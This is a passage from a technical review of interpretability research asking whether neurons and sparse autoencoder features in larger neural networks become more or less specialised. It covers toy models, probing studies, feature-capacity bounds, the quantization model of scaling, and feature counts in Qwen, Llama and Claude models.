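In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied only the number of neurons. They used 512 features, with an average of 8 active at a time, and mixed them into 64 numbers using a fixed random matrix. They then used a layer of ReLU neurons to help recover the original features. To test each neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and added up the neuron's responses. They called the neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the total.

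In experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. Adding neurons also reduced the loss until there was about one neuron per feature. Beyond that, extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones and did little to reduce the loss. But the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature. The researchers suspect that longer training would have raised this fraction in the largest networks.

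Specialisation also depended heavily on how the network was trained. With 1,024 neurons, different learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights) gave the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons that narrowly missed the cut-off for being monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

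This makes it hard to compare trained models of different sizes, because developers usually lower the learning rate as models get larger. If language models respond to the learning rate in the same way, a larger model's neurons could be less specialised because of its lower learning rate rather than its size.

Jermyn and colleagues could produce highly specialised networks at any learning rate by starting the neurons' biases at about −1, so that each neuron was initially inactive unless its input was strong. This slightly increased the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons but reduced it in larger ones, which suggests that specialised neurons are a better solution when there are enough of them. When the network had to compute absolute values as well as recover features, the method was less reliable and also needed a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases towards zero.

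However many neurons the networks had, even the most specialised ones kept a group of polysemantic neurons, which responded to many features. The size of this group roughly matched the number of input dimensions: 33 neurons with 32 dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. These neurons mainly adjust the network's confidence in its output, so their presence doesn't mean the network has run out of neurons. If transformers have a similar group, it would grow with width.

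Extra neurons also cannot undo interference that is already in their input. When the researchers made features more common, so that about 128 were active at once in the 64 input dimensions, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

### Language models

Early studies of trained models gave conflicting answers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 chosen features, from ten categories, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each feature from a small number of neurons. If a probe using one neuron does nearly as well as a probe using hundreds, that neuron carries most of the information about the feature.

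On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but individual features followed several patterns. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while others split into more specific features. For instance, a neuron for words in capital letters might be replaced by one for shouting and another for abbreviations. Splitting makes the neurons more specialised but can make the original feature harder to detect from a single neuron, so a probe for "capital letters" could wrongly suggest that specialisation had decreased.

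Specialisation also depended on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first quarter of the feedforward layers use much more superposition than the rest, with neurons that respond to many unrelated short phrases. The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code.

Probes provide only limited evidence of specialisation. A neuron can reliably detect Python code and still respond to other things that the researchers did not test. Larger models also have more neurons, so the best one for a given feature may be better partly by chance.

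In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. They used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, then scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real values.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that using GPT-4 to explain neurons worked less well on larger models, perhaps because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. A polysemantic neuron would get a low score, since one short explanation cannot cover several unrelated triggers. But a specialised neuron would also get a low score if it detects something hard to put into words, and larger models may well have more such neurons.

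The scores also depended on factors other than model size. OpenAI reports that they rose when it used a more capable model to write explanations, let that model revise them, or trained the model being explained with a different activation function. Humans also wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The decline in scores with size is therefore weak evidence that neurons in larger models are less specialised.

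### Image models

Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the automatic explanations with human judgements. They chose nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and sampled about 84 units from each. A unit was a neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, with about 30 people judging each unit.

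With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, did at least as well as the others. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million made no practical difference. The models' accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, made no practical difference either.

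When the examples were artificial images designed to activate the unit, people did worse, and their scores tended to fall as the models became more accurate. One exception to the general lack of differences was a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, which scored significantly higher than the ordinary version with artificial examples.

This is good evidence that larger image models did not become easier to interpret in this way, but weaker evidence about whether their units became more specialised. If a unit responds strongly to both cats and cars, its nine strongest examples would probably include some of each, so a participant shown a new picture of a cat could still choose correctly. The new images also came from the extremes of each unit's responses, and scores dropped sharply when the researchers used less extreme ones.

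The models covered only a 13-fold range of parameter counts, and they also differed in depth, width and internal design. The experiment shows that a decade of development did not make units easier for people to predict, but it cannot isolate the effect of adding neurons to one design.

### Why the studies disagree

Gurnee and colleagues chose features and looked for neurons that detect them, while Bills and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues chose neurons and checked whether their behaviour was easy to explain or predict. These two approaches can give different results for the same model, and both results can be correct. If a layer grows from 1,000 neurons to 4,000 and the number of specialised neurons grows from 100 to 200, someone looking for particular features finds dedicated neurons for more of them, while someone sampling neurons at random finds that the specialised fraction has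 fallen from 10% to 5%.

These numbers are made up, but Jermyn and colleagues found the same pattern in their toy networks. Once there was more than one neuron per feature, adding neurons raised the number of monosemantic neurons but lowered their fraction. Anyone claiming that neurons become more specialised with size therefore needs to say whether they mean the number or the fraction.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026), a more recent study that covers much larger models, suggests another reason for caution. A neuron may respond to both "river bank" and "savings bank" because it detects the word "bank". A measure that treats the two meanings as unrelated features would count this neuron as polysemantic, although it may represent only the word itself.

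One study compared activations for pairs of sentences whose target words had the same form, the same meaning, both or neither. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

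Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But correcting for shared words in GPT-2 reclassified only 6.5% of such neurons in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call their correction conservative, so the true effect on neuron counts may be larger, but their results don't show that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors.

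The effect could still distort comparisons between sizes. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much more a shared word mattered than a shared meaning, as a fraction of the full range of similarity across their four conditions. This fraction fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through GPT-2's layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so two models could have different average polysemanticity scores only because word detectors occupy a different proportion of their layers.

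In one experiment, disabling neurons that distinguish a word's meanings changed the output more than disabling the same number of other neurons, but the difference was smaller in larger models. The change was three to five times as large in models with up to 345 million parameters, and only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large in models with 12 to 13 billion. Larger models may spread meaning across more neurons. But the experiment was not designed to test the effect of size. The researchers disabled only about 50 neurons in layers of roughly 3,000 to 20,000, so the disabled group was a much smaller share of the largest layers.

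### More neurons without more weights

Adding neurons normally adds weights too, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated them by splitting each neuron into several smaller ones while keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. They copied each neuron and divided its inputs among the copies without overlap. They also copied the outgoing weights, removed the smallest weights in the network to return to the original total, and then trained the network further.

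The researchers first used a task with known features. The input was 32 true-or-false values in eight groups of four, and the network had to determine whether any group had all four values true, so each group acted as one feature. After further training, an unsplit network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting every neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

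The original network had eight neurons for eight groups, enough to avoid sharing, but a separate measurement using the feature capacity defined by Scherlis and colleagues showed that the groups still shared neurons. Their capacities would add up to 8 if each group had a dimension to itself, but in the unsplit network they added up to only 3.9. Splitting raised the total to 7.0 when groups stayed together and to 6.8 when the division was random.

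Random splitting works partly because two groups can share a smaller neuron only if it receives all the inputs of both. Suppose each neuron is split into *a* smaller neurons and each group has *k* inputs. A smaller neuron receives any particular input with probability 1/*a*, so it receives all 2*k* inputs of two groups with probability about 1/*a*²ᵏ. There are *a* times as many neurons, so the expected number of overlaps falls by a factor of about *a*²ᵏ⁻¹. If each group has four inputs and each neuron is split in two, the expected number of overlaps falls by a factor of about 128.

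But a random split can also separate inputs that belong together. In a network with 32 inputs, a given group of four ends up entirely in one half of a split neuron only about 10% of the time. With eight neurons to split, about 43% of groups would not end up entirely in any half. This probably explains much of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

Kong and colleagues also tested image classifiers, where nobody knows the true features. In one experiment, the classifiers sorted photographs into categories using the output of CLIP, an existing image model. The researchers varied both the number of neurons and the number of categories. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy random splitting added:

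| Neurons before splitting | Gain with 40 categories | Gain when categories grow with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 (40 categories) |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2.3 (60 categories) |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.3 (80 categories) |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.9 (100 categories) |

If splitting helps because features compete for neurons, its benefit indirectly measures that competition. By this measure, competition fades as the network gets wider with 40 categories, but persists when the task grows too. Categories are only a rough proxy for features, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, but one would expect this pattern if a growing number of features offsets the benefit of extra neurons.

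Splitting neurons increases their number and gives each one fewer inputs. To test whether any wider, sparser network would perform as well, Kong and colleagues chose each copy's inputs at random, so that copies could share inputs. These random-input networks generally did worse than those whose copies had separate inputs. With neurons split into many parts, they also did worse than the original network. So extra neurons with fewer connections were not enough by themselves.

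The networks with randomly chosen inputs may have done worse because they lost information, so this control does not prove that separating the inputs helped by reducing interference. If four copies each receive a random quarter of the original neuron's inputs, about 32% of the inputs reach none of them.

Jermyn and colleagues had less success with sparse connections. They removed connections at random in their toy networks and found that even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably. Ordinary networks did better with the same amount of compute. One difference is that Kong and colleagues began with a nearly trained network and kept almost all of its connections. In the toy networks, each feature was also spread across all 64 inputs, so a neuron connected to only some of them received a noisier signal for every feature. This spread cannot be the whole explanation, because the features in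 CLIP's output are probably spread out too, and splitting still helped there.

Kong and colleagues worked with small networks and left transformers for future work. They measured accuracy and the geometry of the weights but did not check whether people found the smaller neurons easier to understand.

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to add neurons with little extra computation. Their neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router selects which experts process each token. The birthday estimate suggests how this might affect sharing by chance. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and ten experts with 1,000 neurons each, and only one expert runs at a time. If the router gives each expert a different 100 features, we expect about 5 shared pairs per expert, or 50 in total. We would expect about 500 in an ordinary layer with 1,000 neurons, which takes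 about as much computation to run.

If the router instead sends every feature to every expert, each expert has to fit 1,000 features into 1,000 neurons, and about 500 pairs of features share a neuron in each expert. By this estimate, which covers only sharing by chance, the extra neurons reduce sharing only if the router sends different features to different experts.

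## How many features a network of a given size can learn

Extra width can separate a network's existing features or make room for new ones, so it matters how many features a larger network could take on. Published answers differ enormously, partly because researchers use "capacity" for different limits:

- how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer
- how many features later layers can read from it
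- how many new features the network can compute from the ones it has
- how many features training finds in the data

### Directions that fit in a layer

Suppose we draw r directions at random in m dimensions and want the cosine between every pair to lie between −ε and ε. The chance that a given pair fails is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). There are about r²/2 pairs, so the expected number of failures is at most r²e^(−mε²/2). If this is below 1, at least one possible draw has no failures, so r directions fit whenever

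r < e^(mε²/4)

With ε = 0.1, every pair of directions is within six degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the width squares the number of such directions that fit, from about 28,000 at width 4,096 to about 780 million at width 8,192.

This guarantee limits the overlap between each pair of features, but a reading adds up contributions from every active feature. If ten active features each contribute 0.1, a feature that is off looks fully on. Guaranteeing that k active features contribute at most 1/2 in total requires every cosine to be at most 1/(2k), and the formula then gives a width of 16k² ln r. The 28,000 directions at width 4,096 meet this standard only when five or fewer features are active. A million features with 50 active would need about 553,000 dimensions, more than half the number of features.

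Arranging the features more cleverly would not help much. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a linear readout needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) to work for every combination of k active features out of n. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reading makes little difference. Networks mostly process typical combinations, for which the earlier estimate of order k log n is enough. The number of readable features can still grow exponentially with width if k stays fixed, but at most in proportion to width if each feature's firing probability stays fixed.

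Feature directions also don't have to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy" stored at an acute angle. A network can read "cat" exactly along a direction perpendicular to "happy", and "happy" exactly along a direction perpendicular to "cat". The accuracy of each reading depends on the angle between the reading direction and the other features' directions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features a layer can use.

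### Features a network can compute

A layer also has to compute features that its input lacks. For example, it might compute "a question in French" as the logical AND of "in French" and "a question". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute F such ANDs at once, or that reorder F features. Every feature is on or off, and both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

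Their upper limit comes from a counting argument. Consider an architecture that can perform any reordering of F features, depending on its weights. There are F! reorderings, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(F!) bits, which is about F(log₂F − 1.44). The count for ANDs is similar. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has of order m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, F is at most of order

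m²/log m

This remains true if the network gets a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs wrong, as long as the fraction is below one half.

If each of the 16.8 million weights in a weight matrix of width 4,096 holds 2 bits, the matrix can specify an arbitrary reordering of at most about 1.74 million features, or 425 per dimension. At width 8,192, the limit is about 6.3 million, or 775 per dimension. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights and raises the limit by a factor of 3.6, so the limit scales much more closely with the number of weights than with the number of neurons.

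Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. Each AND is assigned a small, random set of neurons. Both inputs feed that set, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are on. The sets overlap, so unrelated ANDs cause weak false activations, which later steps average out and cut off. The construction needs a width of order √F log F. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, a width of 4,096 is enough for 65,536 ANDs, or 16 per dimension.

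However, this assumes that at most two input features are active. With v active features, the required width grows by a factor of order v2ᵛ log n, which is above 10¹⁶ when v is 50. The construction shows that nearly quadratic growth is possible when inputs are extremely sparse, but it remains unclear whether it is possible with dozens of active features.

The upper limit applies to architectures that can perform every task of a given kind, and a single task can require a much smaller network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of n features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of those features are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives their AND. Other active features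 also set off some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the resulting error small.

With inputs in superposition, their theorem requires a width of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The abstract gives the weaker figure of n^(2/3). Since there are about n²/2 pairs, the number of ANDs grows roughly as the fourth power of width, much faster than m²/log m. The two results are compatible because computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the network doesn't have to store which pairs to compute.

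The formulas describe very large n and may be useless at realistic sizes. If every input feature has its own neuron, the construction needs a width of order log⁸n/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ of a million is about 25 billion. For a million input features, an error of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the width would be 2.5 trillion neurons. Giving each of the 500 billion ANDs its own neuron would take a fifth as many.

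These counts also depend on which parts of the network one includes. The formulas in *The Ball and the Box* imply that a layer with about 9,300 dimensions can store a million features, with 50 active at once, in a way that makes the AND of every pair readable. But each AND has its own readout neuron, so reading them all would take 500 billion neurons.

For computations with many steps, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that remove accumulated errors. A network of width m can then imitate a circuit with about m^1.5 features at each step, if only a few are active at a time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 262,000 features at width 4,096, or 64 per dimension.

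The table shows what happens to each number when the width doubles:

| Quantity | Effect of doubling the width |
|---|---|
| Nearly perpendicular directions | Squared |
| Readable features, fixed number active | Squared, then divided by the number active |
| Readable features, fixed firing probability | 2 times |
| Features per step in a deep circuit | About 2.8 times |
| Limit on arbitrary reorderings, in the example above | About 3.6 times |

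### Whether training finds these solutions

Training may not find the weights that such constructions use. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. In the original experiment, by Braun and colleagues, the network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the target also included a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the network no longer beat the baseline.

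Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the corrected task. A network trained with squared error handled half of the features and dropped the rest. A network of the same size trained with fourth-power error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, handled all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons for each, though its outputs were about a fifth too weak. The number of features a network learns therefore depends on the loss as well as on the network's size.

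A probe may detect a feature that the network never learned and does not use, because even random weights can make features readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable.

### How much information the parameters hold

The amount of information the weights can store also limits the number of features a network can learn. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li used made-up facts to estimate that transformers store about 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. In GPT-style models of different sizes, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

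In a newer experiment with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for its family of transformers. The estimates differ nearly fivefold, so probably no single constant holds for all data, architectures and training. In both sets of measurements with random data, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Turning bits into features requires a cost per feature, which nobody has measured. Suppose, first, that a feature costs 20 bits, roughly enough to pick out one item from a million. Alternatively, suppose it costs one bit for every dimension of the layer, because the network has to store a whole direction. At 3.6 bits per parameter, two of the Pythia models from the opening section would have these limits:

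| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Total storage | 1.1 billion bits | 23 billion bits |
| Features at 20 bits each | 54 million | 1.2 billion |
| Per dimension of each layer | 2,200 | 8,900 |
| Features at 1 bit per dimension | 1.1 million | 5.7 million |
| Per dimension of each layer | 43 | 43 |

The larger model could be four times as crowded if each feature takes a fixed number of bits, but the limit on crowding is the same for both models if that number grows with width. The information limit therefore doesn't settle whether larger models can be more entangled, even if 3.6 bits is exactly right.

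Counting stored facts is also a poor substitute for counting features. A model can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France by linking features it already has, without adding new ones, and a single feature such as "capital city" can help with hundreds of facts. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, models memorised their training data until they ran out of capacity and then began to generalise, which reduced the amount memorised. A model can therefore use the same capacity to store individual examples or features that apply to many examples.

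### Why larger models might learn more features

The main argument that larger models learn more features starts from the observation that the world contains a few common things and very many rare ones. A small model has room only for the features that reduce its error most. A larger model can also learn the next most useful ones. The toy models of Guo and colleagues followed this pattern until there were no more features to learn.

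Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn the argument into mathematics. They divide what a network learns into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill called quanta. The model has three assumptions, which *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises:

- A network learns a number of separate quanta, each of which reduces its loss.
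- It learns the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which the data call on a quantum falls as a power of its rank.

If each prediction depends on one quantum, the k-th most common has frequency

pₖ = k^(−α)/ζ(α)

where α is above 1 and ζ(α), the sum of k^(−α) over all k, makes the frequencies add up to 1. Let the loss be a on predictions whose quantum the network has learned and b on the others. A network that has learned the first q quanta then has an average loss of

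a + (b − a) × (pₖ summed over all k > q) ≈ a + (b − a) q^(−(α−1)) / ((α − 1)ζ(α))

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) assumes each quantum requires c parameters on average, so a network with N parameters learns about N/c quanta. The avoidable part of the loss then falls as N^(−(α−1)).

The Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 for parameter count would make α about 1.35. Under that assumption, a model with four times as many parameters learns four times as many quanta, but its avoidable loss falls by only 38% because the additional quanta are rarer. The last quantum it learns is 6.5 times rarer than the last one the smaller model learned.

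The data impose a limit of their own. If a network must see a quantum τ times to learn it, D training examples are enough for about

q = (D / (τζ(α)))^(1/α)

quanta. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects this exponent to Heaps' law, according to which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. If α is 1.35, doubling the data adds 67% more quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text does not create new rare skills to learn, so only unique data raise this limit.

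We can use the model to estimate how crowding changes with size if we treat each quantum as one feature stored in one layer. In the Chinchilla models, parameters grow as width to the power 2.52, and the total number of dimensions across all layers grows as width to the power 1.52. If parameters limit how many features a model learns, and each feature takes a fixed number of them, doubling the width doubles the number of features per dimension. If each feature instead takes a number of parameters proportional to width, the number of features per dimension stays the same. If data are the limit and grow in proportion to parameters, doubling the width raises the number of features per dimension by only 27%. So even if the long-tail argument is right that larger models learn more features, their layers aren't necessarily more crowded.

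### How well the premises hold

A fixed set of training data contains enough examples to learn only a finite number of quanta. Suppose that α is 1.35 and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a quantum. A trillion tokens would then contain about 1.85 million learnable quanta. If each quantum took 1,000 parameters, a model with 1.85 billion parameters could learn them all, and a larger model would have more room for the same features. These numbers are made up, but they show how the answer to the question about scale could change at some model size if developers ran short of new data.

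Current models may still have many rare features left to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even with 100 passes through the data. Facts aren't features, but this estimate makes it less plausible that models have run out of useful things to learn.

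The assumption that networks learn quanta whole and in order of frequency is more doubtful. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), superposition mixes features and makes the network learn them more evenly. A larger model might then represent the same features more accurately instead of adding new ones, and the number of features counted as learned would depend on the accuracy required.

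Besides having more room to store features, a wider network is more likely to start training with random directions that roughly match a useful feature. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) discusses earlier theoretical work suggesting that this head start could help a model learn tasks that rarely appear in its data. If so, a wider network could learn more features than a smaller one even if the smaller one had room to store them.

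The quantization model's success in predicting loss is only weak evidence that the number of features grows. Michaud and colleagues grouped language models' predictions into skills using the models' gradients, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law that the theory requires. But loss can decline in the same way without a long tail of rare skills. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues in which loss followed a power law on data such as random walks on graphs, which had no explicit power-law structure. In Liu and colleagues' toy models with strong superposition, loss fell as a power of width while the number of represented features stayed the same.

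The exponents do not fully agree with the model either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model can predict the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. If quanta had the same frequencies as words, with α close to 1, the model would predict almost no improvement from extra parameters, but extra parameters clearly do help. So if the model is right, quanta must have a steeper frequency distribution than words, and counting rare words would be a poor way to count quanta.

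Finally, quanta need not match features one-to-one, because a skill may use many features and share some of them with other skills. Learning to add dates, for example, might reuse the circular features for days and months. If new skills mostly recombine existing features, the number of features will grow more slowly than the number of quanta.

### Katta's argument from model shape

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that the theory of superposition and the claim that equally good models all have the same features cannot both be true. The argument relies on Kaplan and colleagues' finding that, for a fixed parameter count, a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss over a wide range of shapes.

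A model with 32 layers of width 1,024 has roughly as many parameters as one with 8 layers of width 2,048, since the parameter count is proportional to the number of layers times the width squared. Suppose both reach the same loss and have therefore learned the same 328,000 features, divided evenly among the layers. The deeper model has 32,768 dimensions in total and the wider one has 16,384, so they store about 10 and 20 features per dimension. But Katta uses the compressed sensing bound to argue that the sparsity of the features determines the number per dimension. The same features are equally sparse in both models when the data are the same, so Katta concludes that one of the assumptions is wrong.

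The contradiction arises only because Katta treats the bound as an equality. Sparsity sets a maximum number of features per dimension, but a model can store fewer. If the maximum were 27, as in the estimate for Pythia-410M above, both 10 and 20 would be possible.

Dividing the features among layers is also questionable. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a feature computed early can remain available to all later layers. If every layer held all 328,000 features, the narrower model would have 320 per dimension and the wider one 160, which reverses the comparison. In real models, some features probably last for many layers and others for only one or two.

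Two models with equal loss don't necessarily have identical features either, since they could learn different rare features of similar value, or even different numbers of features. In the quantization model with α at 1.35, learning 10% more quanta reduces the avoidable loss by only about 3%, which is about 1% of the total loss if a third of the total is avoidable. But learning twice as many would reduce the total by about 7%, so a difference in the number of features learned can't easily explain the factor of two in Katta's example.

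Katta's underlying concern is that performance depends on the number of parameters, while superposition seems to provide room for features in proportion to the number of neurons. He considers letting the number of features grow with the square of width, but thinks this would require a completely new compression scheme. In Adler and Shavit's construction, ordinary superposition can come close to this growth when very few features are active. In the example above, the wider model has four times as many weights in each layer and would need to compute four times as many features there, which is only slightly more than their limit allows. Reading those features is harder because, at a fixed firing probability, doubling the width only doubles the number that can be read. A model's shape could therefore vary without affecting its features only while its layers stay well below Adler and Shavit's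 limit.

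## Counting features in small and large trained models

A larger language model could predict text better because it represents more features, or because it represents the same features with less interference. As the toy models of Guo and colleagues grew, they represented more features until they reached the critical width, and after that they represented the same features with less interference. For trained models, the obvious test is to count the features in a small model and a large one. Published counts rise with model size, but they are counts of sparse autoencoder latents, which depend heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder and which latents they include.

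### Counts from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) counted features in four models from two families, Qwen and Llama, in *ScopeSAE*. A sparse autoencoder usually learns from a single layer, but theirs learns from a layer chosen separately for each token. For each layer in the middle half of the model, the method estimates how much worse the next-token prediction would be if that layer's activations were zero, then picks the layer with the largest estimate. The autoencoder reconstructs that layer's activations using a fixed number of latents per token, which was higher for the wider models.

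The researchers then ran the autoencoder on 10 million tokens and kept the latents that reached an activation above 15 and had at least four active contexts. They call these latents interpretable features, although the rule doesn't test whether they make sense to a person. The last column of the table is calculated from their settings, as explained below.

| Model | Width | Latents | Active per token | Features counted | Share of activation needed to count |
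|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 5.5% |

The count grew 32-fold while the number of parameters grew 16-fold, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more separable factors.

The number of latents explains only part of this growth. Each model received eight latents per dimension, so the largest had 4.6 times as many as the smallest. The count grew by more than that because the fraction of latents that passed the test rose from 6% to 43%. The larger number of active latents per token doesn't explain this rise, because it grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents, so the average latent fired about equally often in all four models.

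The threshold of 15 is a more serious problem. Before training, the researchers rescale each token's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their squares add up to the width. Latent directions have length 1, so a latent with an activation of 15 contributes a vector of squared length 225. That is a quarter of the total at width 896 but only about a twentieth at width 4,096. By this measure, the test is much harder to pass in a narrow model.

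Two latents from the 1B model show how much this could matter. One responds to comparison words such as "than" and reaches an activation of 23.4, and the other responds to the day in a date and reaches 21.1. If they made up the same share of the activations in the 0.5B model, they would reach only 15.5 and 14.0. The first would barely pass the threshold and the second would no longer count, even though both would be just as strong relative to the rest of the activations.

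However, the settings do not guarantee the increase. If all the active latents contributed equally, each would have an activation between 5.3 and 5.7 in every model, and the threshold would be about equally strict at every size. Real latents contribute very unequally, so the truth probably lies between these two cases. Repeating the count with a threshold proportional to the square root of the width would show how much of the growth remains.

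Even if the counts are accurate, they do not show that larger models are more crowded. The method combines 9 layers of the 1B Llama model and 17 layers of the 8B one. The 17 layers have 3.8 times as many dimensions in total as the 9, but the larger model's feature count is only 2.6 times as high. Dividing by the total number of dimensions is crude because a feature can persist through many layers, but dividing by the width of one layer would ignore that the larger model's count draws on more layers.

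The count also depends on the method. On the 1B Llama model, an ordinary autoencoder that reads one layer found 2,916 features by the same rule, compared with 5,319 using layer selection. Layer selection nearly doubled the count, which is almost as large an effect as moving from the 1B model to the 8B one.

### How the dictionary sets the count

Researchers call the full list of latents in a sparse autoencoder its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of three sizes on the same middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

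| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A latent is dead if it never fires on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had more than eleven times as many live latents as the smallest, although the model and the layer were the same. Counting live latents as features could therefore give one million or twelve million for this layer, depending on the dictionary.

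Dead latents are partly a failure of training, and Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce them. But some could represent very rare features. A feature that appears on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens. For a feature that appears on average once in 100 million tokens, the chance is about 90%. The share of dead latents also depends heavily on the training method. With 16,384 latents on the same 1B model, Zeng and colleagues found that 29% of the latents in one standard type of autoencoder ever fired, compared with 97% in another.

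Larger dictionaries tend to add rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. This fits the long-tail argument in the previous section, but it makes models harder to compare. Suppose two models, with widths of 2,000 and 4,000, both represent the same million features. If each dictionary has eight latents per dimension and each latent finds a different feature, the dictionaries would find 16,000 features in the narrower model and 32,000 in the wider one, so the wider model would appear to have twice as many.

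Using dictionaries of the same size for both models can hide a difference in how many features they represent. If one model represents 100,000 features and the other a million, a dictionary with 16,000 latents could find the 16,000 most common features in each, and the counts would be equal. The dictionary has to be large enough that adding latents stops revealing new features, and there is no sign that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet reached that size.

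Another approach is to set a target for the error and ask how many latents each model needs to reach it. The earlier argument that feature counts grow with model capacity rests on a result of this kind, namely that larger models need larger sparse autoencoders. But a wider layer can need more latents simply because it has more dimensions. Take activations with no structure at all, and approximate each one with the best of N random directions. The share of the squared length that this direction captures is about

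2 ln N / m

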